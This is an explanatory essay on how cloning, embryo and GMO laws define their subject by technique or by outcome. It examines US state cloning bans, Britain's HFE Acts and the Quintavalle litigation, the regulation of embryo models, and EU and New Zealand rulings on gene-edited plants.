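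It is less clear whether a law should forbid embryo splitting, which produces twins on purpose. Canada's definition covers it because the chromosomes may come from a single "embryo" as well as from a person. Montana's definition also refers to another embryo, so a child who is born alone still counts as identical to the unused half. Montana Legislature's *Scientific research -- exception* (2023) exempts fertility treatment unless the doctor specifically intends to produce a genetically identical child, and a doctor who splits an embryo might say they intended only one healthy baby. In Connecticut, a prosecutor would have to argue that the embryo was "a living human being". That argument would also cover ordinary IVF, because an IVF transfer induces an embryo's genes to develop past gastrulation too.

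Montana, Connecticut and Canada do not ban making an embryo by fertilising an egg that carries chromosomes from a skin cell, because the embryo does not contain any one person's full set of genes. In Missouri and Illinois, transferring the embryo to a uterus is probably lawful, because a sperm fertilised the egg and the egg came from a woman, even though its chromosomes did not.

Michigan's definition probably covers the Oregon method. The researcher moves a skin cell's nucleus into an emptied egg, which is how the statute describes nuclear transfer, and does so to produce an embryo. Adding sperm later makes no difference. Most of the embryos stop growing, but that would not help the researcher because the penal code also punishes attempts. The best defence is that the Michigan Legislature limits "somatic cell" to a cell that "is not and will not become a sperm or egg cell", and the Oregon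 method aims to turn a skin cell's chromosomes into those of an egg. A judge could accept that argument, or could reply that the skin cell itself never becomes an egg and only gives up its nucleus. The risk of ten years in prison would discourage researchers from testing the argument in court.

Iowa and Arkansas avoid the problem by confining cloning to "asexual" reproduction, which Counsel Stack's *Arkansas Statutes* (2026), a copy of the code in a free legal database, defines as reproduction "not initiated by the union of oocyte and sperm". A prosecutor could point out that a drug, not the sperm, set the Oregon eggs dividing, but Arkansas would still require a virtually identical copy, which the embryo isn't. Rhode Island's former ban exempted fertility procedures not specifically intended to produce an identical child, as well as "mitochondrial, cytoplasmic, or gene therapy", according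 to Rhode Island General Assembly's *Chapter 387*.

Virginia's 2001 law has no such safeguard in its definition. It covers creating a human being by moving a nucleus "from a human cell from whatever source" into an emptied egg. Those words seem to include the Oregon method and mitochondrial replacement, in which a doctor moves the nuclear DNA from a woman's egg into a donor's emptied egg so that her child will not inherit a mitochondrial disease. Michigan's law uses the narrower term "somatic cell," which excludes egg nuclei.

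Michigan's wording is both too narrow and too broad, but its breadth is the more urgent problem. Nobody has demonstrated cloning a human from iPS cells, and a clinic determined to copy somebody would probably still use nuclear transfer, which the ban covers. Researchers have already fertilised eggs made from skin cells, however, and the people who would want such eggs are infertile patients hoping for a child. Because the law names the technique, it would punish this use too.

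### Banning the birth while keeping the research

Defining cloning by technique helped states that wanted to allow cloned embryos for research but not for reproduction. Both uses begin with nuclear transfer, so a legislature can name that technique and ban it only when the purpose is reproduction.

Iowa's definition of cloning includes nuclear transfer "for implantation" but excludes nuclear transfer "performed for the purpose of creating embryonic stem cells." According to the Iowa Legislature's *Human Stem Cell Research and Cloning* (2026), the chapter exists both to give patients access to stem cell therapies and to prohibit reproductive cloning. California, which had already banned cloned pregnancies, went further in 2004, when voters amended the state constitution to let researchers derive stem cells from nuclear transfer and created an institute to fund the work.

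A definition based on identity makes it harder to protect research, because a cloned embryo in a dish is already genetically identical to its donor. The Council of Europe's protocol forbids creating a "human being" identical to another and leaves open whether an embryo is one. When the Dutch government signed, it declared that it took the term to mean only somebody who has been born. Montana's ban avoids the question by referring to an intended birth, and Maryland's by adding that it does not prohibit creating stem cell lines for research on therapies. An outcome definition can therefore protect research too, but the drafter has to say at what stage the outcome counts.

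The New Atlantis objects that some of these compromises make an embryo's protection depend on how it was made. Massachusetts forbids creating embryos by fertilisation for research, yet allows researchers to create them by nuclear transfer, parthenogenesis (starting an egg's development without sperm) or "other asexual means". Missouri also forbids fertilisation solely for research but allows nuclear transfer. Whatever one's view of embryos, this distinction creates a practical problem. The Oregon team used nuclear transfer and then fertilisation on the same egg, and the Massachusetts law does not specify which rule applies to an embryo that fits both the permission and the prohibition. In Missouri, the fertilisation would probably make the experiment illegal, although the state's voters had set out to protect nuclear-transfer research.

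The case for protecting nuclear transfer has also weakened. Scientists wanted cloned embryos largely because they could yield stem cells that matched a particular patient. iPS cells also match their donor, and, as Denker notes, scientists can make them without destroying an embryo.

### Bans that expire and definitions that officials can update

A legislature that expects its definition to become outdated can give the law an end date, as several have. Israel's 1999 law forbade cloning for five years, and New Zealand and Russia also passed time-limited laws. Canada instead required a parliamentary review within three years. Sunset clauses in US states have had varied results.

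California's 1997 ban was due to expire on 1 January 2003. The legislature replaced it in 2002 and improved the definition, which is how supporters of sunset clauses hope they will work. Louisiana's 1999 ban on cloned births expired in 2003 without being renewed. The state later barred public funding for nuclear transfer and protected health workers who refuse to take part in cloning, but by 2015 it still had no law against cloning itself.

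Rhode Island's 1998 ban was set to expire in 2003. The legislature renewed it in 2002, let it lapse in 2010 and re-enacted it in 2013. Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Health and Safety* simply replaced the expiry date of July 2010 with July 2017. The new text still named nuclear transfer and embryo splitting, three years after Kwok and colleagues warned that bans of this type would miss iPS clones. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to rethink a definition, but they can just as easily change the date. Rhode Island General Assembly's *Cloning of human beings prohibited* marks the ban as expiring on 7 July 2017, and Counsel Stack's *Cloning of human beings prohibited* (2026) still does, so the ban seems to have lapsed again, although the definitions of nucleus and egg remain in the code.

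Kwok and colleagues opposed automatic expiry. They took no position on whether cloning should be legal if it became safe, but they wanted a ban to last until there was persuasive evidence of safety and society had agreed to accept the practice. They argued that such an important decision should follow public and legislative debate and "should not occur simply because a ban was not renewed". Louisiana's experience supports them. NBAC wanted a sunset clause because it expected evidence on safety to change. The two positions are compatible if the deadline forces a review without ending the ban, and Canada's mandatory review is closer to that arrangement.

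When California replaced its cloning law in 2002, it also let officials change a definition without a new statute. The new law prohibits both cloning a human being, which it defines by nuclear transfer, and "human reproductive cloning", which it defines as creating a fetus "substantially genetically identical to a previously born human being". Either is enough to break the law, so the second definition covers a clone made from iPS cells, which the first misses. Arkansas's ban applies only when there is both nuclear transfer and genetic identity.

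Because of the phrase "previously born", the legality of transferring a split embryo seems to depend on timing. If a clinic transfers both halves together, neither twin is a copy of somebody already born, but if it freezes one half and transfers it after the first twin's birth, the second pregnancy appears to be illegal.

The legislature authorised the state's Department of Health Services to "adopt, interpret, and update regulations" to define more precisely which procedures count as reproductive cloning. The department could use this power to list tetraploid complementation by name, or to say that delayed twins are not clones, without waiting for a bill. It probably could not add something outside the statutory definition, such as a child whose egg and sperm both came from one person, because "more precisely" suggests clarifying the category rather than enlarging it. The New Atlantis describes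 the power but mentions no regulation made under it.

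## How did Britain's embryo law cope with cloning and then with embryo models?

Britain banned one kind of cloning in 1990, more than six years before Dolly the sheep was announced, but the ban did not cover the method that produced her. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 grew out of a 1984 report by a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The Act created a regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), and made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without an HFEA licence. It also barred the HFEA from licensing certain things, including replacing the nucleus of a cell of an embryo with a nucleus from another person or embryo, which is roughly how people in the 1980s expected cloning to work.

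Dolly's method avoids that ban because the technician replaces the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, not of a cell of an embryo. The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", and included an egg in the process of fertilisation. Nuclear transfer uses no sperm, and an electric pulse or a chemical starts the egg dividing. Fertilisation never begins, so the result is outside the definition at every stage. On a literal reading, this put cloned embryos outside the whole scheme, because the licensing rules, the 14-day limit on growing embryos in a laboratory and the controls on placing embryos in a woman all applied to "an embryo".

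Ministers and the HFEA maintained that the Act covered cloned embryos, and the HFEA's refusal to license cloning for patients depended on that view. In January 2001 Parliament approved regulations that let the HFEA license embryo research into serious disease. Ministers expected some of this research to use nuclear transfer.

### Nineteen days without a ban

Bruno Quintavalle of the ProLife Alliance, a small anti-abortion party, opposed cloning, but he took the government to the High Court to seek a declaration that the law did not cover it. A win would leave cloning unregulated and force the government to ask Parliament for a new law, which opponents could try to turn into a full ban.

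On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with him. The government had asked Crane to read a few extra words into the definition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only for embryos created by fertilisation. Crane ruled, with some reluctance, that this would be an "impermissible rewriting and extension" of the text.

From that day no British statute stopped a doctor from trying to clone a child, and a few fertility doctors abroad were publicly promising to do it. The government hurried the Human Reproductive Cloning Act through Parliament, and it became law on 4 December. Its single offence was placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", with a maximum sentence of ten years. The drafters had less than three weeks, yet their wording covers new methods better than Michigan's because it allows only embryos created by fertilisation and forbids all others.

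The emergency Act did not cover research. Until the Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002, a British laboratory could in theory have made cloned embryos without a licence and grown them with no legal time limit.

### How the Lords read the definition

In March 2003 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously rejected Quintavalle's appeal. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, reasoned that a court should read a disputed phrase in light of the whole statute and the problem that led Parliament to pass it. In 1990 the problem was that scientists could create and use live human embryos outside the body without any legal control. Some members of Parliament wanted to forbid the research and others wanted to license it, but nobody proposed leaving part of it uncontrolled. Lord Steyn concluded that the Act's protective purpose was "plainly not intended to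 be tied to the particular way" an embryo came into being (quoted in Jackson 2024, *Regulating embryo models in the UK*).

To decide when an old statute may cover a new thing, the Lords took a test from Lord Wilberforce's dissent in a 1981 case about whether nurses could carry out a method of abortion that doctors had developed after the Abortion Act. Under this test, a court should ask whether the new facts are of the same kind as those Parliament had dealt with. It should be more reluctant to extend a statute that is narrow, and more reluctant still when the new thing is "different in kind or dimension". It must never fill a gap by guessing what Parliament would have done. Lord Wilberforce had used the test to refuse to extend the Abortion Act to the new method.

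Lord Bingham found that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos because they are living human organisms, very similar to embryos of the same age made from egg and sperm. The Act's phrase "where fertilisation is complete" seemed to exclude them, but he read it as fixing the moment when protection starts. Parliament had taken fertilisation for granted because in 1990 there was no other way to create a human embryo.

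He illustrated the limit of this method with a hypothetical old statute about dogs. A court could not extend it to cats, but it could apply it to an animal that people regard as a dog now but did not when Parliament passed the statute. So the method works only if the new thing belongs in the old category regardless of how it was made.

As a fallback, Quintavalle's side argued that if judges could read "embryo" by its purpose, they could read the ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell the same way, to cover cloning by any nuclear transfer. The Lords declined because the cell that loses its nucleus in cloning is an egg, not part of an embryo, and they saw no evidence that Parliament had meant to forbid outright a procedure it had not foreseen. They therefore interpreted "embryo" by its purpose but the ban literally, so scientists could clone embryos for research with a licence from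 the HFEA, as the government had wanted. One can defend the difference on the grounds that a regulator judges each project under the licensing scheme, so widening it commits Parliament to less than widening an absolute prohibition does.

The objection that the judges rewrote the statute has some force. Parliament mentioned fertilisation in its definition of an embryo when it could have left it out. Creating an embryo without a licence is also a crime, so the Lords' reading widened a criminal offence beyond what a biologist would have understood from the text. Quintavalle had asked only for a declaration, so nobody was imprisoned, but American courts, which put great weight on fair notice, would probably have found the case harder. Hart would add that Parliament had no intention about cloned embryos for the Lords to discover.

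The rest of the statute also fitted cloned embryos badly. The 14-day limit ran from the day egg and sperm were mixed, which never happens in cloning. The consent rules protected people whose eggs or sperm went into an embryo, but did not cover anyone who had given a skin cell. Although the judges could bring cloned embryos under the statute, they could not rewrite its rules to suit them.

The HFEA issued its first licence for research on cloned embryos in 2004, to a team in Newcastle. Parliament could have overruled the Lords, but in 2008 it wrote their result into the Act. That is decent evidence that the judges had guessed correctly what legislators wanted, though it comes from a later Parliament than the one whose words they were interpreting.

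### The 2008 redesign

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008 amended the 1990 Act so that it no longer relied on one definition of "embryo" for both research and treatment. For research, the drafters wanted a wide definition, so that the HFEA would control any embryo however a laboratory made it. For treatment, they wanted a narrow class of embryos that a doctor may place in a woman.

Parliament widened the research definition of an embryo by deleting the reference to fertilisation. An embryo is now "a live human embryo", and the term includes an egg undergoing any process capable of resulting in one. Embryos that mix human and animal material have their own rules. The 14-day limit now runs from the start of the process of creating the embryo. Jackson observes that the definition contains the word it defines. Following the Lords, she takes it to mean that the Act regulates embryos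 that are live and human, with "embryo" keeping its ordinary meaning.

For treatment, Parliament replaced the emergency Act with a permitted list. A doctor may place in a woman only a "permitted embryo". Its egg must come from a woman's ovaries and its sperm from a man's testes, and nobody may have altered the DNA in the egg, the sperm or the embryo, or added any cell to the embryo. The drafters did not need to foresee each technique that these conditions rule out. An embryo made by nuclear transfer does not qualify because no sperm fertilised the egg. Nor does an embryo like those that the Oregon team made from skin cells, because the egg's own chromosomes are gone, or a clone made like the iPS mice, because someone has added cells to the helper embryo.

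A list like this deliberately bans more than its purpose requires, and it excludes the infertile patients whom Michigan's law threatens unintentionally. Its wording, like that of Illinois's list, also seems to allow half of a split embryo, so only the HFEA's licensing prevents this.

Parliament also let ministers update the research definition. Under section 1(6), the Secretary of State may make regulations that expand the terms "embryo", "eggs", "sperm" or "gametes" if scientific or medical developments make it "necessary or desirable". Both Houses must approve the regulations. If the power had existed in 1997, a minister could have added cloned embryos within months of the announcement of Dolly, and the Quintavalle litigation would have been pointless. No minister had used the power by the time Jackson wrote.

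### Two named techniques in 2015

Ministers have used a different updating power, which lets them add to the permitted list only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Mitochondrial replacement combines the mother's nuclear DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria, so the embryo contains DNA from three people and does not meet the requirement that its DNA be unaltered.

The Mitochondrial Donation Regulations of 2015 made an exception for two procedures and described the steps of each. In maternal spindle transfer, the technician moves the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor egg whose own chromosomes have been removed, then fertilises it. In pronuclear transfer, the technician fertilises both eggs first. For some hours, the chromosomes from egg and sperm stay in two separate packets called pronuclei. During that time, the technician removes the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised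 egg and replaces them with the parents' pronuclei. This closely resembles the nucleus replacement banned in 1990, but the 2008 Act had repealed that ban.

The House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128. The HFEA must also approve each patient. Ten years after the vote, the Newcastle team reported the first eight babies, all born after pronuclear transfer.

Britain here used a technique-based definition to grant a permission. This is a good use for one, because a permission that names its method too narrowly only makes some patients wait, while a ban that is too narrow fails to prevent harm. Researchers were also studying a related method that uses polar bodies, the tiny cells that an egg discards as it matures. The regulations do not cover it, so Parliament would have to give a new approval before a clinic could offer it. The process is slow, but it gives officials time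 to examine the safety evidence for each method separately.

The power has a narrow purpose. Ministers could not use it to permit eggs made from skin cells for women who have no eggs of their own, so permitting them would take a new Act.

### A ban on placing "an embryo"

The permitted list depends on the word "embryo", which Parliament had stopped defining. An embryo model is a structure that a laboratory grows from stem cells, without egg or sperm, to imitate an early embryo. The stem cells may come from a donated embryo or, more often, from reprogrammed skin cells. Many models copy only one part of development. The more complete ones, which the International Society for Stem Cell Research calls "integrated", contain the tissues that would form the body as well as those that would form the placenta and membranes.

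Scientists want embryo models because, as Jackson reports, up to 70 per cent of human embryos never lead to a live birth and nobody fully understands why. Donated embryos are scarce, but a laboratory could make hundreds of thousands of models. It could also use them to test whether a medicine harms early development, a purpose for which the HFEA cannot license the use of real embryos.

Jackson concludes that embryo models are probably not embryos under the British Act. The dictionaries she consults define an embryo as unborn offspring or as what develops from a fertilised egg. Most scientists do not call the models embryos, and the HFEA works on the assumption that the Act does not apply. The Supreme Court could decide otherwise by following the House of Lords' decision in Quintavalle. Jackson thinks this would strain the statute, because in 2003 nobody doubted that a cloned embryo was an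 embryo and the only question was whether the Act covered it, whereas there is no such agreement about models.

If the HFEA is right, British scientists may grow models for any purpose and for any length of time without a licence. The Act also requires the HFEA to refuse a licence for work on embryos if scientists could do the same work without them, so as the models improve, research moves from strictly controlled embryos to uncontrolled models.

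The Act forbids placing in a woman "an embryo other than a permitted embryo". If an embryo model is not an embryo, the prohibition does not cover it, and Jackson concludes that a doctor could lawfully transfer one to a woman's uterus. The ban on placing a human embryo in an animal has the same gap. A model grown from somebody's skin cells is also a genetic copy of that person, but both times Parliament legislated against cloned births, it created an offence that applies only to embryos.

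No clinic is about to try this. Jackson stresses that a transfer would endanger the woman, breach the doctor's professional duties and go against a consensus of scientists and clinicians. The legal gap may also be narrower than it looks. If a pregnancy began, a prosecutor would argue that anything capable of growing into a baby is a live human embryo in the ordinary sense, and could cite Quintavalle, where the Lords refused to limit the word to embryos made by a particular method. But by then it would be too late to protect anyone. If the transfer failed, as it very probably would, the prosecutor would have little evidence that the thing transferred had been an embryo.

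Ministers could close the gap with regulations under section 1(6). Jackson objects that once regulations make models "embryos", every rule for embryos applies to them, and the HFEA has no authority to apply a lighter version. Scientists already working with models would have to stop and apply for licences. The regulations might instead cover only models that somebody intends to place in a uterus, which would leave laboratory research unaffected. Whether section 1(6) allows ministers to define an embryo by what someone intends to do with it is untested.

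### Australia's wider definition

Australia's legal definition of an embryo already covers embryo models. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* (Holm, 2025) quotes the definition, which has two branches. The first covers a human egg that has been fertilised and has begun to divide. The second covers an entity with a human genome that arises from "any other process that initiates organised development", if it has the potential to reach the stage at which the primitive streak appears. The primitive streak is a line of cells that forms at about 14 days and marks the start of the body plan.

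In 2021 two teams, one of them in Melbourne, announced human blastoids, models of a blastocyst. Australia's embryo research regulator decided that blastoids made from reprogrammed skin cells met the second branch and were therefore legally embryos, so scientists there now need a licence to make them. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, says this interpretation has "effectively halted" such research in Australia. The Council was arguing against a similar step in Britain and gives no figures, but Jackson predicts that section 1(6) would have the same effect.

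The Dutch definition covers a cell or connected system of cells with "the capacity to develop into a human being". It is wider still because it applies whatever the cells' origin, but narrower because they must be able to develop into a whole person.

| Law | What makes something an embryo | Cloned embryo | Embryo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 1990 text | completed fertilisation | not covered on the High Court's reading, covered on the Lords' | not covered on a literal reading |
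| UK since 2008 | being "a live human embryo" | covered | regulator assumes not covered |
| Australia | fertilisation, or potential to reach the primitive streak | covered | blastoids covered, according to the regulator |
| Netherlands | capacity to develop into a human being | covered if it has the capacity | covered if it has the capacity |

### Can anyone know what a model could become?

The Australian and Dutch definitions depend on a future outcome. Holm points out that nobody has to test an individual embryo from egg and sperm, because plenty of embryos like it have become people. There is no such record for a new type of embryo model.

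The stem cell scientist Nicolas Rivron and colleagues propose looking for "tipping points" at which a model would deserve an embryo's protection. They would check how closely the human model's development in the dish matches an embryo's, and whether similar models made from animal cells can produce live, fertile animals. Holm replies that by the time a human model develops exactly as an embryo does, researchers have already made the thing the rule was supposed to control. He adds that the animal test works only if animal models always reach each stage before human ones, and he sees no reason to assume that.

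His other objection is that "a model" has no fixed identity. A Lego Ferrari with one brick removed is still the same model, but enough changes make it something else. A laboratory can replace the placenta-forming cells of an embryo model with those from a real embryo, which might greatly change what it could become. The helper embryo played a similar role for the iPS mice. If a regulator had approved the model before that change, the approval would have been for something different.

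Putting an embryo model in a woman's uterus would settle the question of its potential, but Jackson rules this out as an unacceptable risk to the woman and any child. She therefore calls a model's potential "for the time being, unknowable". She also notes that, oddly, British law as the HFEA reads it would allow the experiment.

Australia chose a lower threshold, which researchers can test in a dish by growing the model to see whether a primitive streak appears. But a scientist who gets a positive result from an unlicensed model has shown that she was breaking the law. In practice somebody has to decide beforehand whether a model meets the threshold, as the Australian regulator did, and the only evidence is how much the model resembles an embryo. For models, a definition based on potential therefore seems to work as a standard that an official applies by judging similarity. That is tolerable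 for licensing, but it gives poor notice of what counts as a crime when the penalty is a long prison sentence.

Measuring age doesn't help much either. A model has no day of fertilisation to count from, and Jackson cites evidence that some models jump to a stage equivalent to day 17 without forming a primitive streak.

The British scheme does not formally depend on potential, since it gives embryos that could never survive the same protection as healthy ones. Yet the regulator, the HFEA, justifies the scheme by the embryo's potential. According to its briefing for peers, *House of Lords debate* (2026), this potential makes the human embryo different from all other human tissue. If that is the reason for the scheme, the HFEA will find it hard to explain why an embryo model with the same potential needs no licence.

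### Reform by December 2026

British scientists have so far relied on a voluntary code of practice for embryo model research, published in 2024 by the University of Cambridge's reproduction research centre and the Progress Educational Trust (PET), a charity. PET's *First dedicated guidance for embryo model research published by experts* says the code was meant to be reviewed regularly to keep up with the science.

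The Nuffield Council thinks the code is a good start but not enough for the long term. Its report *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (2024) sets out three stages: embedding the code, strengthening regulatory control, and then settling a permanent scheme. The Council wants Parliament to amend the 1990 Act to treat models and embryos as legally distinct, prohibit people from implanting models in a woman or an animal for reproduction, and create a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial of lighter rules. The ban on implanting would close the gap that Jackson found.

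Treating models as legally distinct from embryos would bring back the old difficulty, because Parliament would have to define a model, and the obvious way is by its origin in stem cells. Two indistinguishable objects would then fall under different rules because they were made differently. Holm reports that the legal scholar Emma Cave accepts this even for a perfect replica, but he thinks no consistent policy could allow it. Cave's position is easier to defend if, as Holm believes, the rules for embryos were a political compromise with no single principle behind them. Her position would still not settle how to classify a model that contains placenta cells from a real embryo.

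Parliament could ban implanting embryo models without deciding whether they are embryos. A British version of Illinois's ban could forbid placing anything other than a permitted embryo in a uterus to start a pregnancy, with an exception for ordinary eggs and sperm.

The government has shown little urgency about regulating embryo models. The HFEA suggested in 2023 that amending the Act to allow some statutory regulation of them might be proportionate. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron told peers that the government had made no formal assessment of the options, according to Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025).

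On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords, which no longer acts as a court, debated whether fertility law was adequate. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, said embryo models "may verge on becoming real human embryos" and called for a distinct way of regulating them. She also wanted Parliament to let ministers extend the 14-day limit by regulation and to provide for eggs and sperm made from other cells, which scientists may currently use in research but not to start a pregnancy. The Bishop of Chelmsford opposed any extension of the limit. The HFEA's briefing for the debate asked for stronger patient protection, powers over online clinics and the power to impose fines, but did not mention embryo models.

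Baroness Blake, replying for the government, said it could not reform the Act in the current session of Parliament but was considering its options. Deech asked for a select committee and a draft bill, as there had been before the 2008 Act, and warned that the work might take years.

The Nuffield Council is also reviewing the 14-day rule, with a citizens' summit of more than 100 people, and promised its final report for autumn 2026. The report does not appear to have been published by 3 December, when the Council updated its *Public dialogue* page.

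## Why did process-based GMO laws run into trouble with gene editing?

Barley without a working copy of the *Mlo* gene resists powdery mildew, a common fungal disease. Some Ethiopian barley has this resistance naturally. German researchers produced it with X-rays in 1942, and a breeder today could produce it by disabling the gene with CRISPR. EU law lets farmers sow the Ethiopian and X-ray barley like any other, but requires a risk assessment and an authorisation for the CRISPR barley, even if it has the same DNA change as the X-ray barley.

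Embryo models raise the possibility that two indistinguishable things will fall under different rules because of how they were made. EU law has treated plants this way since 2018, and a new regulation will partly end this in 2028.

### Three lists of techniques

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) controls the sale of GMOs and their release into the environment. It defines a GMO as an organism, other than a human being, whose genetic material has been "altered in a way that does not occur naturally" by mating or natural recombination. That phrase can refer to either the breeder's method or the resulting change in the plant. Cutting a gene with a laboratory enzyme does not occur naturally, but it can result in the loss of a few letters of DNA, which happens often in plants in the field.

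The Directive's annexes contain three lists of techniques. The first names some that produce GMOs, such as using a virus to splice DNA into an organism, or injecting it. This list is not exhaustive, because genetic modification occurs "at least" through the techniques on it. The second names techniques that do not count as genetic modification, including in vitro fertilisation. The third, Annex I B, names techniques that do modify genes but that the Directive does not cover. The important one is mutagenesis, or causing mutations.

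Breeders traditionally create mutations by exposing seeds to radiation or to a chemical that damages DNA at random. They grow thousands of plants from the seeds and keep the few with a useful change. The European Commission was already proposing to exempt such plants from GMO rules in 1988, according to Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GMOs. The reason given in Recital 17, part of the preamble to the EU's GMO Directive, is that certain techniques have a long history of use and a "long safety record".

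A breeder whose plant falls under the Directive must assess its environmental risks, notify a national authority and wait for consent before growing it outdoors. Selling it also requires labelling, tracing and monitoring it.

### Does the exemption cover an edited plant?

A CRISPR edit that adds no foreign DNA causes a mutation, so the word "mutagenesis" seems to cover it. But the reason in recital 17 does not, because CRISPR editing arrived more than ten years after the Directive and had no safety record. Drafters in 2001 had little cause to choose between the word and the reason, since the kinds of mutagenesis that breeders then used satisfied both. Bennett Moses's example of the word "mother" before in vitro fertilisation shows the same difficulty.

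Annex I B also requires that an exempt technique not involve "recombinant nucleic acid molecules", meaning DNA or RNA joined in a laboratory from separate pieces. Many breeders start an edit by inserting a gene for the cutting enzyme, then cross the plant and keep offspring that inherited the edit but not the inserted gene. Others put the enzyme straight into the cell. Under a strict reading, the first plant could be regulated and the second exempt, although the two may end up identical.

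National officials had to guess whether gene-edited plants counted as GMOs. In 2015 Sweden's Board of Agriculture took the view that some did not, but the EU Court of Justice ruled otherwise in July 2018. The Swedish plant scientist Stefan Jansson was growing an edited cabbage at the time. According to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018), he told *Nature* that he had photographed it before and after the ruling and that it was "still the same plant". He wondered whether he now had to remove it.

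### The 2018 ruling

The case began when Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and eight other associations objected to French rules that exempted all mutagenesis. They were particularly worried about herbicide-tolerant crops produced this way. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, asked the EU Court how to interpret the Directive.

An Advocate General, who advises the judges before they decide, said in an opinion in January 2018 that he saw no link between the mutagenesis exemption and recital 17, Inf'OGM reports. On his reading, the condition about recombinant molecules was the only limit on the exemption, so many edited plants would have fallen outside the Directive.

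Kamann (2018), in *Judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union*, separates the court's ruling into two holdings. The first is that mutagenesis produces GMOs, because it alters genetic material in a way that does not occur naturally and is not on the Directive's list of techniques that do not count as genetic modification. The Directive's exemption for mutagenesis supports this reading, since the drafters would have had no reason to include it if the resulting plants were not GMOs.

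The second holding limits the exemption to techniques that breeders have conventionally used in a number of applications and that have a long safety record. The Court found that the word "mutagenesis" alone did not settle which techniques the drafters meant, so it turned to recital 17 and the Directive's purpose. The Conseil d'État had suggested that the new techniques might carry risks like those of inserting a foreign gene, because a direct edit can produce the same effects and breeders can make new varieties far faster and in far greater numbers. The Directive's preamble states that the effects of releasing living organisms may be irreversible and requires precaution. The judges concluded that exempting techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001 would defeat the Directive's purpose.

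Member States may still set their own rules for the exempt techniques if they respect EU law, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs* (2018). France could therefore have regulated X-ray barley, as the farmers wanted.

Britain's House of Lords had also relied on a statute's purpose in the Quintavalle case, but it asked whether a cloned embryo was the same kind of thing as an ordinary one. If the EU judges had asked the same question about Jansson's cabbage, they might well have exempted it along with irradiated cabbages. Instead, they asked how much experience there was with the method, and there was very little.

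EU Law Analysis reports that some scientists called the decision "catastrophic" and others "absurd". The decision is a defensible reading of the text, because the preamble gives a safety record as the reason for the exemption, but it is weaker as a judgment about risk. The judges took the comparison with foreign genes from the referring court's question and did not test it against scientific evidence. The ruling also made it hard for new techniques to qualify for the exemption, because breeders can hardly get the plants authorised and so cannot easily build a long European safety record with them.

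### Mutating seeds and mutating cells

After the ruling, French judges had to decide which breeding methods were old enough to be exempt from GMO rules. Breeders can expose whole seeds to radiation or chemicals, or they can do the same to loose plant cells in a dish and grow new plants from the survivors. The Conseil d'État treated the dish method as new and ordered the government to bring it under GMO rules. The Commission and several Member States objected, and the question went back to the EU Court of Justice as case C-688/21.

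In February 2023 the EU Court ruled that a variation on a traditional method loses the exemption only if its new features are likely to cause different kinds of genetic changes or cause them at a different rate. The effects of growing cells in a dish do not remove the exemption on their own, because breeders already use cell culture in techniques that the Directive does not treat as genetic modification.

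The Court therefore decided whether two techniques were the same by comparing what each did to the DNA. Any law that lists techniques will require such decisions, because breeders constantly modify their methods and someone has to judge when a modified method has become a new one. But the judges applied this outcome test only to variations on an old method. An edit that makes exactly the change an X-ray could make is still not exempt, because it uses a different process.

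### New Zealand's closed list

New Zealand's High Court had reached a similar result four years before the first EU ruling, without any argument about precaution. A 1996 law on new organisms treats an organism as genetically modified if laboratory techniques have changed its genes, and regulations from 1998 list the exceptions, including chemical and radiation mutagenesis. Scion, a forestry research institute, asked the Environmental Protection Authority whether pine trees edited with two early gene-cutting tools would count. The Authority said they would not, because the edits resembled chemical mutagenesis.

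The Sustainability Council, a campaigning trust, appealed and won in 2014. The judge held that the list was complete, so the Authority could not add a technique on the grounds that it resembled one already listed. Only the government could add one, by changing the regulations. When ministers amended the regulations in 2016, they confirmed this narrow reading. The exemption now refers to chemical and radiation treatments in use on or before 29 July 1998.

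New Zealand's cutoff date makes the rule clear to breeders, who only have to check whether a treatment was in use in July 1998 and don't have to argue about a "long safety record". But safe use, however long, doesn't qualify a later method for the exempt list. Ministers could update New Zealand's list, whereas the European Commission could not amend the Directive's lists of techniques. The ministers used this power to keep edited plants off the list.

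In December 2024 the government introduced a Gene Technology Bill that would have a regulator sort organisms by risk and would exempt changes that conventional breeding could also produce. Parliament's Health Committee reported on it in October 2025. The 1998 list applies until a replacement takes effect.

### A difference that no test can find

A foreign gene is fairly easy to detect, because a laboratory can search food for a DNA sequence that the crop does not naturally have. EU law therefore requires anyone who wants to sell a GMO to supply a method for detecting, identifying and quantifying it. A laboratory may also be able to detect a small edit, such as eight missing letters in a barley gene, but it cannot tell whether CRISPR, X-rays or a natural mutation removed them.

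The EU's network of GMO laboratories found in 2023 that analysis cannot distinguish products with identical DNA sequences, whether they arose in nature, by conventional breeding or by editing. The preamble to the new law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), relies on this finding.

This created problems for both developers and inspectors. Honest developers had to provide a test that could not exist. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes the result as a "regulatory limbo" in which authorisation was impossible in practice. Inspectors could catch dishonest or careless sellers only through paperwork. An importer of grain from Argentina, which treats many edited plants as conventional, might not have the paperwork and might not know that it was missing.

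Verfassungsblog considers whether this could be solved by sequencing large samples from every lot of seed and building a database for inspectors to check plants against. This would be expensive and would probably fail, because plants mutate all the time and no offspring is genetically identical to its parent. Inspectors would find thousands of differences and still have to work out which ones a person had made.

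### Reasons to care about the method

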